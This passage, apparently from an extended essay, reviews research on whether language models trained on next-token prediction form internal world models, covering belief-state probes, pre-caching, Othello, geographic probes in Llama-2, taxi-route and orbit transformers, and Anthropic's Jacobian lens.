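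The argument shows that we can't infer how a system works from how it was trained. But it gives no reason to think that the inner workings are rich. For that, Alexander relies on interpretability research, mainly one Anthropic study of line breaks. Predictive coding is also an influential theory, not a settled one. The comparison leaves out a difference that matters to Bender and Koller, which is that sensory input comes from the world while text comes from people writing about it. Alexander lists this difference among the objections he hopes to answer later.

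Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers no longer train their models only to predict. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the weights according to how well the model does at a task, so its probabilities are no longer purely a forecast of text. ChatGPT may well be able to predict that a dirty joke ends with a swear word and still steer towards a different ending. This is a good reason not to call current chatbots pure predictors, but reinforcement learning can't explain why Othello-GPT represents more than the next token needs, because that model was trained only to predict.

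### Three bits

Suppose a text consists of groups of three bits. The first two, a and b, are coin flips, and the third is c = a XOR b, which is 0 if a and b are equal and 1 if they differ. A model has just read a.

| Value of a | Chance that the next bit is 1 | Possible continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 00 or 11 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 01 or 10 |

Knowing a doesn't help predict the next bit, b, but it is needed to predict c, the bit after that. A perfect predictor has a loss of one bit on a, one on b and zero on c, or two bits per group. A predictor that no longer has access to a can only guess c, so its loss is three bits per group.

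A recurrent network can't look back at earlier positions, so it has to carry *a* forward in the single state it passes from each position to the next. A transformer can instead use attention to fetch *a* from its earlier position after reading *b*, then compute the XOR in the small network that follows. The value of *a* is already available at that position because the hidden state there starts out as the token's embedding. In this example, a transformer therefore needs to keep *a* accessible, but doesn't need to compute anything more when it reads *a*.

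Processing information early helps a model when later tokens depend on the result. Suppose a text starts with ten numbers and later states how many of them are prime. The model could test all ten just before stating the count, but it would then have to fit ten tests into one pass through the layers. It is much easier to test each number at its own position and store the result in the cache. At that position, the result does not help predict the next token.

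### Beliefs about a hidden state

Real text doesn't come divided into groups, so a reader also has to work out where in the pattern they are. Shai and colleagues studied this with hidden Markov models, simple machines that move between hidden states and emit a token with each move. An observer who knows how the machine works but sees only its tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state. This set of probabilities is the observer's belief state. After each token x, the observer updates it as follows:

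η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here η is the row of current probabilities, and entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the chance that the machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. The bold **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

One of their examples emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats this forever. Its three hidden states correspond to what comes next. An observer who starts with no idea of the machine's state has these beliefs:

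| Tokens seen | Belief that a 0, a 1 or a random bit is due | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after next is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The forecast for the next token is equally uncertain after 01 and after 10, but the observer knows which state the machine is in only after 01. An observer who remembered only the forecast couldn't tell the two cases apart and would do badly at predicting the token after next.

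Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers keep such beliefs by training small ones, with four layers and hidden states of 64 numbers, on the output of two machines. The first machine has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about its state can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and the beliefs of a perfect observer form a fractal. The researchers used linear regression to map the transformer's final-layer hidden states to beliefs, and the plotted results showed the same fractal.

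The fractal emerged gradually in training. A map fitted on 20% of the data still produced it when applied to the other 80%. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs made every point collapse to the centre of the triangle, so the regression had not simply imposed the shape. But the fractal is weaker evidence of surplus knowledge than it looks, because for this machine the probabilities of the three possible next tokens determine the belief state exactly. A network that represented only its next-token forecast would still contain enough information to draw the fractal.

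The second machine repeatedly emits two random bits and their XOR, with nothing to mark where a group begins. It provides a real test because a perfect observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. This time the regression failed on every layer taken alone, including the final one, but succeeded on the hidden states of all layers joined together. Shai and colleagues then found that distances between the belief states in the network closely matched distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Differences in next-token forecasts explained far less (R² = 0.31).

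Joining the layers gives the regression many more inputs, which makes a good fit easier. But the fit improved as the network's predictions improved, so training evidently contributed to it. It also makes sense that the regression failed on the final layer, because by then the network can drop distinctions that don't affect the next token.

An older theorem establishes that a recurrent network can predict the next token perfectly only if its state keeps everything from the past that helps predict the whole future. Shai and colleagues propose something similar for transformers, across all the layers at each position, but only as a hypothesis, because attention can look back at earlier positions. Good prediction also doesn't require the linear arrangement they found, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the XOR process without it. Shai and colleagues did not edit the hidden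 states, so their experiment shows that the networks encode these beliefs but not whether the networks use them.

*What Arranges Features in Activation Space?* later extended this finding to a process that no finite hidden Markov model can generate but that has a compact quantum-mechanical description. It reports that transformers and three kinds of recurrent network all learned the predictive states of this process, and that a single linear map with a constant offset was again enough to read them.

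### Differences that pay and differences that come free

No sequence of text distinguishes every state of the world, so prediction can't reward a model for learning all of them. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, worked out which ones it does reward. Suppose an encoding keeps some states of the world apart and merges others. The lowest loss a model can reach with that encoding is then

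H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

where Y is the next token, C the context, W the state of the world and X what the encoding retains of it. The first term is unavoidable uncertainty. The second is the price of merging, meaning the information about the next token that the encoding has thrown away. It is zero exactly when the encoding merges only states that lead to the same next-token probabilities in practically every context in training.

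A model can merge two different states of the world with little increase in its average loss. For example, two equally likely states might matter in only one context, where one leads to "yes" and the other to "no". If that context makes up 1% of the training text, merging the states adds one bit of loss there and 0.01 bits per token on average. Dalla Riva predicts that pressure towards simplicity first removes the distinctions that reduce loss the least. A model could then have a nearly perfect loss but fail when users ask mainly about the rare context.

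The theorem also limits what either side of the dispute can claim. A perfect predictor may merge two states of the world if no text can distinguish them, which makes one of Bender and Koller's worries precise. Merging states that the training texts do distinguish makes predictions worse. The theorem describes the best possible encoding but doesn't guarantee that training finds it. Dalla Riva's experiments used very small transformers and treated the languages of a few translated books as the states of the world.

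Models may also keep distinctions that don't improve their predictions, because keeping them takes few resources. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes transformers trained on random walks over a grid. In one version, every walk had to return to its starting point after 20 steps, and obstacles blocked some squares so that at three different positions the walker could go only up or down, with equal probability. The networks distinguished these positions even though predicting the next step didn't require it.

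The cause was how the first attention step computes position. It averages the vectors for all moves so far, and because opposite moves have opposite vectors, the average is the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps. This takes little computation, discards the order of the moves, which no longer matters, and produces coordinates whether or not the next step depends on them. Recurrent networks reached the same loss and also tracked position, which they had to do because they couldn't look back at earlier moves, but they mixed it with other information and had no separate stage for computing it.

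### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A hidden state may contain information that helps predict later tokens even if training didn't put it there for that purpose. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) names two explanations for why such information is there. Under pre-caching, the model computes information at one position because it will be useful at later positions, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions.

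Language models can learn pre-caching, which means computing information at one position that helps only with later predictions, because training minimizes the total loss across all positions. Attention lets the prediction at position 20 use hidden states from position 5, so training also adjusts the weights to make the state at position 5 more useful for position 20. Wu and colleagues invented myopic training to block this. Later positions can still read earlier states, but their losses no longer influence how the model computes those states. Any remaining usefulness to later positions must come from breadcrumbs, which are features computed for the current prediction that also help later ones. The increase in loss compared with ordinary training measures how much pre-caching helped.

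The first experiment uses a task that strongly favours pre-caching. At each position the model receives a random number x and a switch. If the switch is off, it has to output x. If it is on, it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. With pre-caching, a two-layer transformer can compute one sine at each position in the first layer and add up ten of them in the second. Without it, the model has to compute all ten sines in a single layer.

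With the switch on 30% of the time, the loss was 0.003 after normal training and 1.03 after myopic training. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26, so the myopic model had learned very little. Probes found sin(10x) in the first layer of the normally trained model. The probes couldn't have computed it from x, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relation. When the switch was on only 1% of the time, the model still computed sines in advance, although about 90% of them would never be used (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

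### Three routes for the training signal

Rofin and colleagues built on this work to explain where individual features come from. They split the training signal for any hidden state into three parts that add up exactly to the whole.

- The direct part comes from the next token's loss and passes through that hidden state.
- The pre-cached part comes from losses at later positions and reaches the hidden state through attention.
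- The shared part doesn't pass through that hidden state at all. It matters because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that training develops in one place tends to appear in others.

They tested the division on two small tasks. In both, the model reads ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three and then predicts ten more. In the Majority task, the second half repeats the most frequent token from the first. In Conditioned Majority, it repeats the token that most often followed "A". No feature the model computes while reading the random half can help it predict the next token there.

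The researchers blocked pre-caching with myopic training and blocked sharing by using separate weights for the two halves. Probes recovered features that were useless for the next token least well when both were blocked, and better when either was allowed. Blocking pre-caching did not hurt performance on Majority as long as the weights were shared, but it cut accuracy on Conditioned Majority from at least 99% to 76%. In Conditioned Majority, the first layer marks every token that follows an "A", and the second collects the marked tokens. The marks alone don't improve predictions, so myopic training doesn't reinforce them.

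This also helps explain the surplus in Othello. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer model and called a square useful at a given moment if changing its disc's colour would change the set of legal moves. They fitted probes to the finished model, then repeated the training run with the same starting weights and data. At each step they measured how far each part of the signal moved the hidden states towards the values the probes read in the finished model. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and positive numbers mean that part of the signal helped build the feature.

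| Part of the signal | Useful squares | Squares irrelevant to the next move |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For irrelevant squares, the direct part was indistinguishable from zero, while the other two were positive. Sharing seems to matter most, because a square that makes no difference on this move may decide what is legal on the next one, and the same weights have to compute the board for both moves. The lack of a direct signal would explain why the model represents irrelevant squares less accurately. These numbers come from a single training run and cover only the 16 central squares.

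### How much ordinary language needs

Results for language are less clear than those for games and sine waves. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with normal training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that couldn't see earlier tokens. Myopic training thus preserved about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier tokens, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

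Researchers also trained a model to use the hidden states of a normally trained GPT-2 as well as possible for predicting only the next token at each position. Its loss was 3.26, barely lower than the normal model's. GPT-2 was therefore giving up very little accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones.

In Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models plan ahead in a way that small ones can't. But they started from models that had already gone through normal training, so the gap may have grown partly because larger models had more to relearn in a short training run.

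Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap with tiny four-layer models trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The average loss over ten runs was 2.53 with pre-caching and 3.29 without it. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean probability that the myopic models gave the correct token was less than half that of the normal models. Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching, but their evidence supports a narrower claim because they measured loss rather than coherence and trained for only 1,000 steps. Part of the difference from GPT-2 may be due to how slowly myopic models learn.

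Probes identified parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well with and without pre-caching. Unlike the other features tested, information about how far into the original story a passage came depended more on pre-caching than on the direct signal in the middle layers.

How much a model represents about later tokens also depends on the kind of text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's processing of the prompt reveals about tokens it will produce later. On text from a formal grammar, this information declined steadily with distance and mostly concerned the next few tokens. On a long path-finding task, where the best first step depends on the destination, the information stayed comparatively high.

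Retraining a large model for such tests would cost too much, so Rofin and colleagues looked for traces of pre-caching in one that was already trained, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state down into a few active features out of many thousands. They erased one feature at a time and divided its total effect on later predictions by its effect on the next one. A high ratio suggests pre-caching. The ratio was 0.011 for a feature that responds to the word "An", as expected for a word that mainly constrains the next word. It was over 13,000 for a feature that responds to class and method definitions in computer code. Features related to code and formal structure were unusually common at both extremes.

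Rofin and colleagues then trained a linear map to predict tokens further ahead from a single hidden state. The map relied less on features with high ratios than on the others. They regard this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, because the map should rely most on high-ratio features if pre-caching makes such forecasts possible. The result is good evidence about forecasts that a linear map can make on ordinary text. But such a map would miss a stored result that later layers still have to process, like the sines in Wu and colleagues' task. It also reflects what helps on average, so it would hardly be affected by the rare passage in which a later word has to constrain the ones before it, as a rhyme does.

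## Maps of the world and of Manhattan: how accurate the internal picture is

Researchers can check probes of an Othello model against the exact board state, but ordinary text rarely comes with such a reference. Two exceptions are geography, where every city has a known latitude and longitude, and artificial worlds that researchers build, such as a street network or a simulated solar system. These cases let researchers examine more closely how accurate a model's internal picture is and whether good predictions are a reliable sign of an accurate picture.

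### Latitude and longitude in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Meta's Llama-2 models. They fed in names of places, people, works and news events, and fitted linear regression probes to predict coordinates or a date from the hidden state at the last token of each name. The table gives the R² on names not used in the fitting, for hidden states 60% of the way up the network.

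| Names | Number | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

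Larger models had more accurate maps, and more powerful nonlinear probes hardly improved the fit. The world map was good but the New York map was poor, probably because few people write about individual bridges and schools.

A high R² doesn't require a map inside the model, though, as Gurnee and Tegmark point out. Suppose the hidden state only records which country a place is in, with a separate direction m_c for each country c that is 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. A linear probe can then predict

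latitude = Σ_c w_c · m_c

by setting w_c to the central latitude of each country, roughly 46 for France and 27 for Egypt. This probe would put Lille and Marseille at the same point, but it would still get a high score on a world map. The geometry would all be in the probe's weights, which the researchers fitted to real coordinates.

Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe, then had the probe locate places in that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing would give 0.5. For the 70B model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong coordinates. Leaving out whole boroughs of New York raised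 the error from 0.262 to 0.433, close to the level of random guessing. Leaving out a century of historical figures made almost no difference (0.115 against 0.119).

The country-only explanation is therefore incomplete, but Gurnee and Tegmark call this only weak evidence for a real map. A model that also stored which larger region each place belongs to, such as "Scandinavia" or "West Africa", would pass much of the test without having any coordinates.

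### How much of the map is in the words

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same regressions without a language model. He used static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that usually appear near it, and averaged the vectors of the words in each name. These averages predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and years of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Nearby places share languages, foods and weather, and writers describe them in similar words, so word associations alone are enough to estimate roughly where a place is.

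Llama-2 clearly does better, but according to Barenholtz mostly at assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Within a country or century, every representation he tried ordered the items poorly. Much of the remaining gap came from ambiguous or multi-word names. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the people, matched Llama-2 7B on years of death and the smaller Pythia-2.8B on coordinates.

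This result makes a successful probe weaker evidence that Llama-2 has an internal map, but it doesn't show that the model lacks one. Any model trained on text would presumably learn geography from word associations. If Llama-2 then used what it learned as a map, for example to work out which of two cities is further north, coming from word associations wouldn't make it any less of a map.

There is little evidence on whether models use these internal maps to predict text. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons in Llama-2 7B whose activity followed location or date. They set one date neuron to a series of fixed values while the model completed prompts stating that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", and this changed the predicted decade in all three cases. Switching off one location neuron hurt predictions most in descriptions of climate, and switching off another hurt them most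 in phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in", where the next word was "Europe". These neurons affect the output, but a model doesn't need coordinates to predict something as coarse as a climate zone or a continent.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) later edited positions directly, though for objects in a described scene and not for cities. It used probes to find a three-dimensional subspace that appeared to encode where objects were, moved an object within it, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. The edits worked in 446 of 600 cases. They worked every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79% of the time for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". In a true three-dimensional layout, "in front" and "behind" are two ends of the same axis, so an edit that works for one should work for the other. The model seems to use something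 like a vertical and a horizontal axis, but the evidence for a depth axis is weak.

### A transformer trained on taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a case where they could define exactly what a complete internal map would have to do, which the examples of cities and scenes leave open. They used pickup and drop-off points from New York taxi records and a Manhattan street network with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 one-way links to generate routes as text. Each route consisted of a start, a destination, a list of compass directions such as "N NW NE E", and an end token. They trained transformers on these routes without giving them a map.

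One model was trained on 2.9 million shortest paths, another on 31 million paths that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks. All three chose a legal next move nearly 100% of the time. The shortest-path model also found the true shortest route for 97% of the start and destination pairs it had not seen in training.

Checking whether a model's next move is legal is a weak test of whether it has recovered the rules of a game. Vafa and colleagues show this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns of 1,000 rows until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. A predictor can therefore be almost always right and still have recovered almost none of the rules,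 although it would need to recover them completely to be right about every legal move after every possible history.

### Two tests on four junctions

Vafa and colleagues therefore devised two tests that check more than one move ahead. A small street network with four junctions at the corners of a square, and no street along the top, shows how they work.

| Junction | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| A (north-west) | south to C |
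| B (north-east) | south to D |
| C (south-west) | north to A, east to D |
| D (south-east) | north to B, west to C |

Every ride starts at C. (In the full model, the destination also matters, because a ride may end only there.)

The compression test compares rides that end in the same place. The ride "east" ends at D, and so does "north, south, east", which first goes up to A and back. The same continuations, such as "west, north", are therefore legal after both rides. The researchers sample continuations from the model after one ride and check whether the model also accepts them after the other, meaning that it gives each move a probability above 1%. The model fails on this pair if, for example, it accepts "west" after the short ride but not after the long one. The score is the share of pairs that the model passes.

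The distinction test compares histories that lead to different places. "North" ends at A, and "east, north" ends at B. South is the only legal move at both, so the next token can't show whether the model tells them apart. The continuation "south, east" can, because it is legal from A and illegal from B. Recall is the share of continuations legal from A but not B that the model accepts after "north" and rejects after "east, north". Precision is the share of continuations the model separates in this way that are in fact legal from A but not B.

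| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with changed street lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model almost always distinguished different places, but half the time it treated the same place differently depending on how the taxi had got there. The other two models did badly on everything.

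Vafa and colleagues drew the map that each model's routes implied. They generated 6,400 rides and matched each one to real streets, adding an invented street only when no real one fit. Even the random-walk model's map was a tangle, with streets labelled north-west that ran east and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they took correct rides and changed moves at random at the model's error rate. The map from those rides looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors alone did not explain the tangle.

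The flaws had practical consequences. In one test, the researchers replaced some of each model's moves with the legal moves to which it gave the lowest probability, always leaving a route to the destination. With 1% of moves replaced, the shortest-path model's share of valid rides fell from 99% to 66%, and with 10% replaced, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model still produced 93% valid rides with half its moves replaced, but only 51% with three quarters replaced.

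### A good map that the model sometimes misreads

These tests use only the model's outputs, which can be wrong even if its internal map is right, for example if the model loses track of its position on the map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of the random-walk model to find out whether its errors came from the map itself.

They found an accurate map of Manhattan in the model's hidden states. For each junction, they averaged the hidden states of rides passing through it and used these averages to identify the taxi's position in new rides. In layer 18, this was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of junctions. They also used linear probes to read off where streets led. At junctions not used in fitting, the probes named the next junction correctly for 89.2% of legal moves, compared with 0.03% with shuffled labels.

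The model also used this map. In one test, the taxi was at a junction next to its destination, and Beckmann and colleagues edited the hidden state to put it at a different neighbouring junction, from which the destination lay in another direction. The model made the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when the edit used random junctions and 0% without an edit. A separate pair of directions in the hidden state encoded the compass bearing of the destination. When the researchers removed this pair, more than 99% of moves remained legal, but the share of long rides that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%.

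The errors came from overlap between the model's representations of junctions. It encodes more than 4,500 junctions with directions that lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so noise that resembles another junction can outweigh a faint signal for the true position. The model then picks a move that is legal at another junction but not at the true one. This happens mostly when a ride is already long and the destination is still far away. Such situations made up 0.1% of training, 5.4% of the test rides and 57.4% of the test rides' illegal endings. The random errors in Vafa and colleagues' control were not concentrated in such situations, so the control doesn't rule out the possibility that the model has a good map.

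The compression test had a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories, 94 of which had failed the test. In every pair, the hidden states placed both histories at the right junction. The model went wrong later, during the long continuations.

This explanation is convincing but incomplete. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the true position, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success under detours rose from 63% to 72%, but 28% of attempts still failed. Vafa and colleagues also got tangled maps when they drew start and destination pairs the same way as in training, so unfamiliar distances can't be the only cause.

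The original verdict largely holds for the models trained on shortest paths. In the shortest-path model, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of junctions with at least 90% accuracy, and their street probe was right for 23.5% of moves. (The 12.7% is not directly comparable with the 91% from Vafa and colleagues, which is the share of examples in which their probe named the current junction correctly.) The shortest-path model produced nearly perfect routes despite its poor internal map, while the random-walk model's output implied a tangled map even though its internal map was good. A model's output can therefore make its internal map seem better or worse than it is.

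The difference is most likely due to narrow training data. A collection of shortest paths contains no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, so training on it does little to teach a model the streets it would need to recover. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where the model trained on random games kept playing legally under forced detours, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Model size seems to matter less, since a smaller transformer that Beckmann and colleagues trained on random walks handled detours better than the large one, although their maps were of about the same quality.

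### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Kepler predicted planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their paths. Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits learns something closer to Kepler's ellipses or to Newton's law.

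Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the planets' positions, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins to turn positions into tokens. The model's predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. For predictions one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

The researchers then trained the model further to output the gravitational force on a planet at each moment, giving it the true force for 1% of the positions in our own solar system. Its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger version with many solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. From five samples of the model's predictions, the program found five different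 formulas, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). None made physical sense. When the researchers replaced the transformer with a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

In making that comparison, Vafa and colleagues allowed for the fact that nobody could work out the force on a planet from its path alone, since a planet's mass has practically no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that each planet's largest was 1, which removes the mass. In the larger test, they included two true forces from every system in the training data, so that only the distance remained to be worked out. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses do affect the motion, and the formula was still wrong.

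Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the coordinates were converted into tokens. Each bin's token starts with a random vector, so the model has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. They found that, in the trained model, a linear map from the token vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. With positions this imprecise, the model can hardly compute distances, let alone their inverse squares.

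They fed a transformer the coordinates as plain numbers instead and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. What it learned then depended on how far back it could look. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to all the earlier positions, as Kepler had. With only the last two positions, it developed an internal representation of force. Newton's law makes two positions enough, because for a short time step Δt

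r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) − GM·Δt²·r(t)/|r(t)|³

where r is the planet's position relative to the sun, M the sun's mass and G the gravitational constant. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun. In Liu and colleagues' data, every sun had the same mass. In the original data the mass varied, and a model that saw only two positions could not have determined the pull.

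This reply also affects what should count as a world model. An ellipse with the sun at one focus accurately describes an orbit, so a network that fits one has learned something true about planets. But it hasn't learned Newton's force law, which carries over to other problems and is what the force test tested for. Training on orbits alone didn't favor Newton's description over Kepler's, because both predicted the orbits equally well.

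### Merging positions that allow the same moves

The force test is one case of a general method that Vafa and colleagues call an inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise one way rather than another when the examples fit both. The method can also be applied to Othello.

1. Give every board position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the model further on 100 game histories with the labels of the boards they lead to.
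3. Record the labels it predicts for other histories.
4. Start again from the original model with new random labels, 100 times in all.

If the model generalises by board position, it should always give the same label to two histories that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to histories that lead to different boards. A transformer trained on Othello games and then on 100 examples of this task scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A network with random weights given the same 100-example training scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict moves had not made the model generalise by board position.

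The model did generalise by legal moves to some extent. Its score for separating different boards was 0.63 when the boards allowed different moves, but only 0.46 when they allowed the same ones. Models showed the same pattern in a much simpler world, a line of five positions where a walker can step left, step right or stay. They were worse at telling apart the three inner positions, which all allow the same three moves. One would expect this if training rewards a distinction only as far as it improves predictions.

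"Merge" is a little too strong, because the models keep some information that distinguishes positions with the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained the same kind of model to report which colour had more discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for a network that started from random weights. The legal moves alone don't determine the disc count, so the pretrained network must have had more of the board available than its generalisations from 100 examples suggested. Similarly, Beckmann and colleagues found that junctions with the same legal moves have similar directions in the taxi model's hidden states, but the researchers could still tell nearly all of them apart. This similarity helps the model, because when it confuses two such junctions, its next move is usually still legal.

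### Large language models

In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also ran their tests on eight general-purpose models, on a small scale. The models read statements about three people in three seats, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which statements could be added, and its compression score was 0.21. The best of the models, a version of Qwen 1.5, scored 0.53.

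The 2025 study gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, and asked them to predict the remaining force values. Most of their answers were poor, and the formulas that fitted those answers were not Newton's law, which all three models could presumably have stated. The prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so the models may have done badly only because they didn't recognise the problem. The researchers who tested GPT-4 and these three models had no access to the hidden states, so they could not check, as Beckmann and colleagues did for the taxi model, whether the internal picture was faulty or the model failed to use a good one.

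## The unspoken step in a two-step question

Only the companies that build models such as GPT-4 and Claude can record their hidden states. Anthropic's interpretability researchers used this access to study questions that a model answers in one token but that seem to need two steps. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". A person would probably think of a spider and then recall how many legs it has, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

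The right answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps. Many texts mention webs and eight legs together, so the model could have learned to connect them directly. Yang, Kassner and colleagues illustrate this problem in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* with the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Answering in two steps means recalling that she was born in 1984, then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But a model may often have read her name near "United States", or may just guess a common answer. The researchers therefore left out questions whose first and last terms might have occurred together in the training text.

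Researchers with access to a model's hidden states can look for the middle step directly. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before answering "Austin", the model activated internal features for Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route.

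That method traces a separate circuit for every prompt. A year later, Wes Gurnee and 15 colleagues at Anthropic introduced one that takes less computation, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Researchers compute the lens once per model and can then apply it to any text.

### The Jacobian lens

A small change to one number in the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t passes through the remaining layers and affects the final states at that position and all later ones. These effects are roughly proportional to the change, and the Jacobian is the table of the proportions. The entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of a final state per unit change in the j-th number at layer ℓ.

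Gurnee and colleagues computed Jacobians on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each and averaged them over passages, starting positions t and affected positions t′:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

To read a hidden state, they multiply it by this average table and then apply the model's usual last steps, a normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_ℓ h_ℓ ) )

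This gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the state, on average across contexts, makes the model more likely to output now or later.

Without averaging, the lens would not separate a concept from how the model is using it in a given prompt. On the prompt about webs, strengthening "spider" in the hidden state makes "8" more likely. But few of the 1,000 passages involve a question about legs, so the average should mostly reflect the model's tendency to say "spider".

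Each token's J-lens vector at layer ℓ is its row of W_U J_ℓ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which uses the lens to compare language models with vision models, explains why a small push along this vector raises the token's average score more than an equally small push in any other direction. Let u be the vector that the last layer uses to score the token. On a single prompt, the direction at layer ℓ that raises the score fastest is the transposed Jacobian times u. Averaging is linear, so the average of these directions over all prompts is J_ℓᵀu, which is the token's J-lens vector.

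### Two older lenses

The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged. The tuned lens also fits a linear map for each layer, but trains it to match the model's final prediction.

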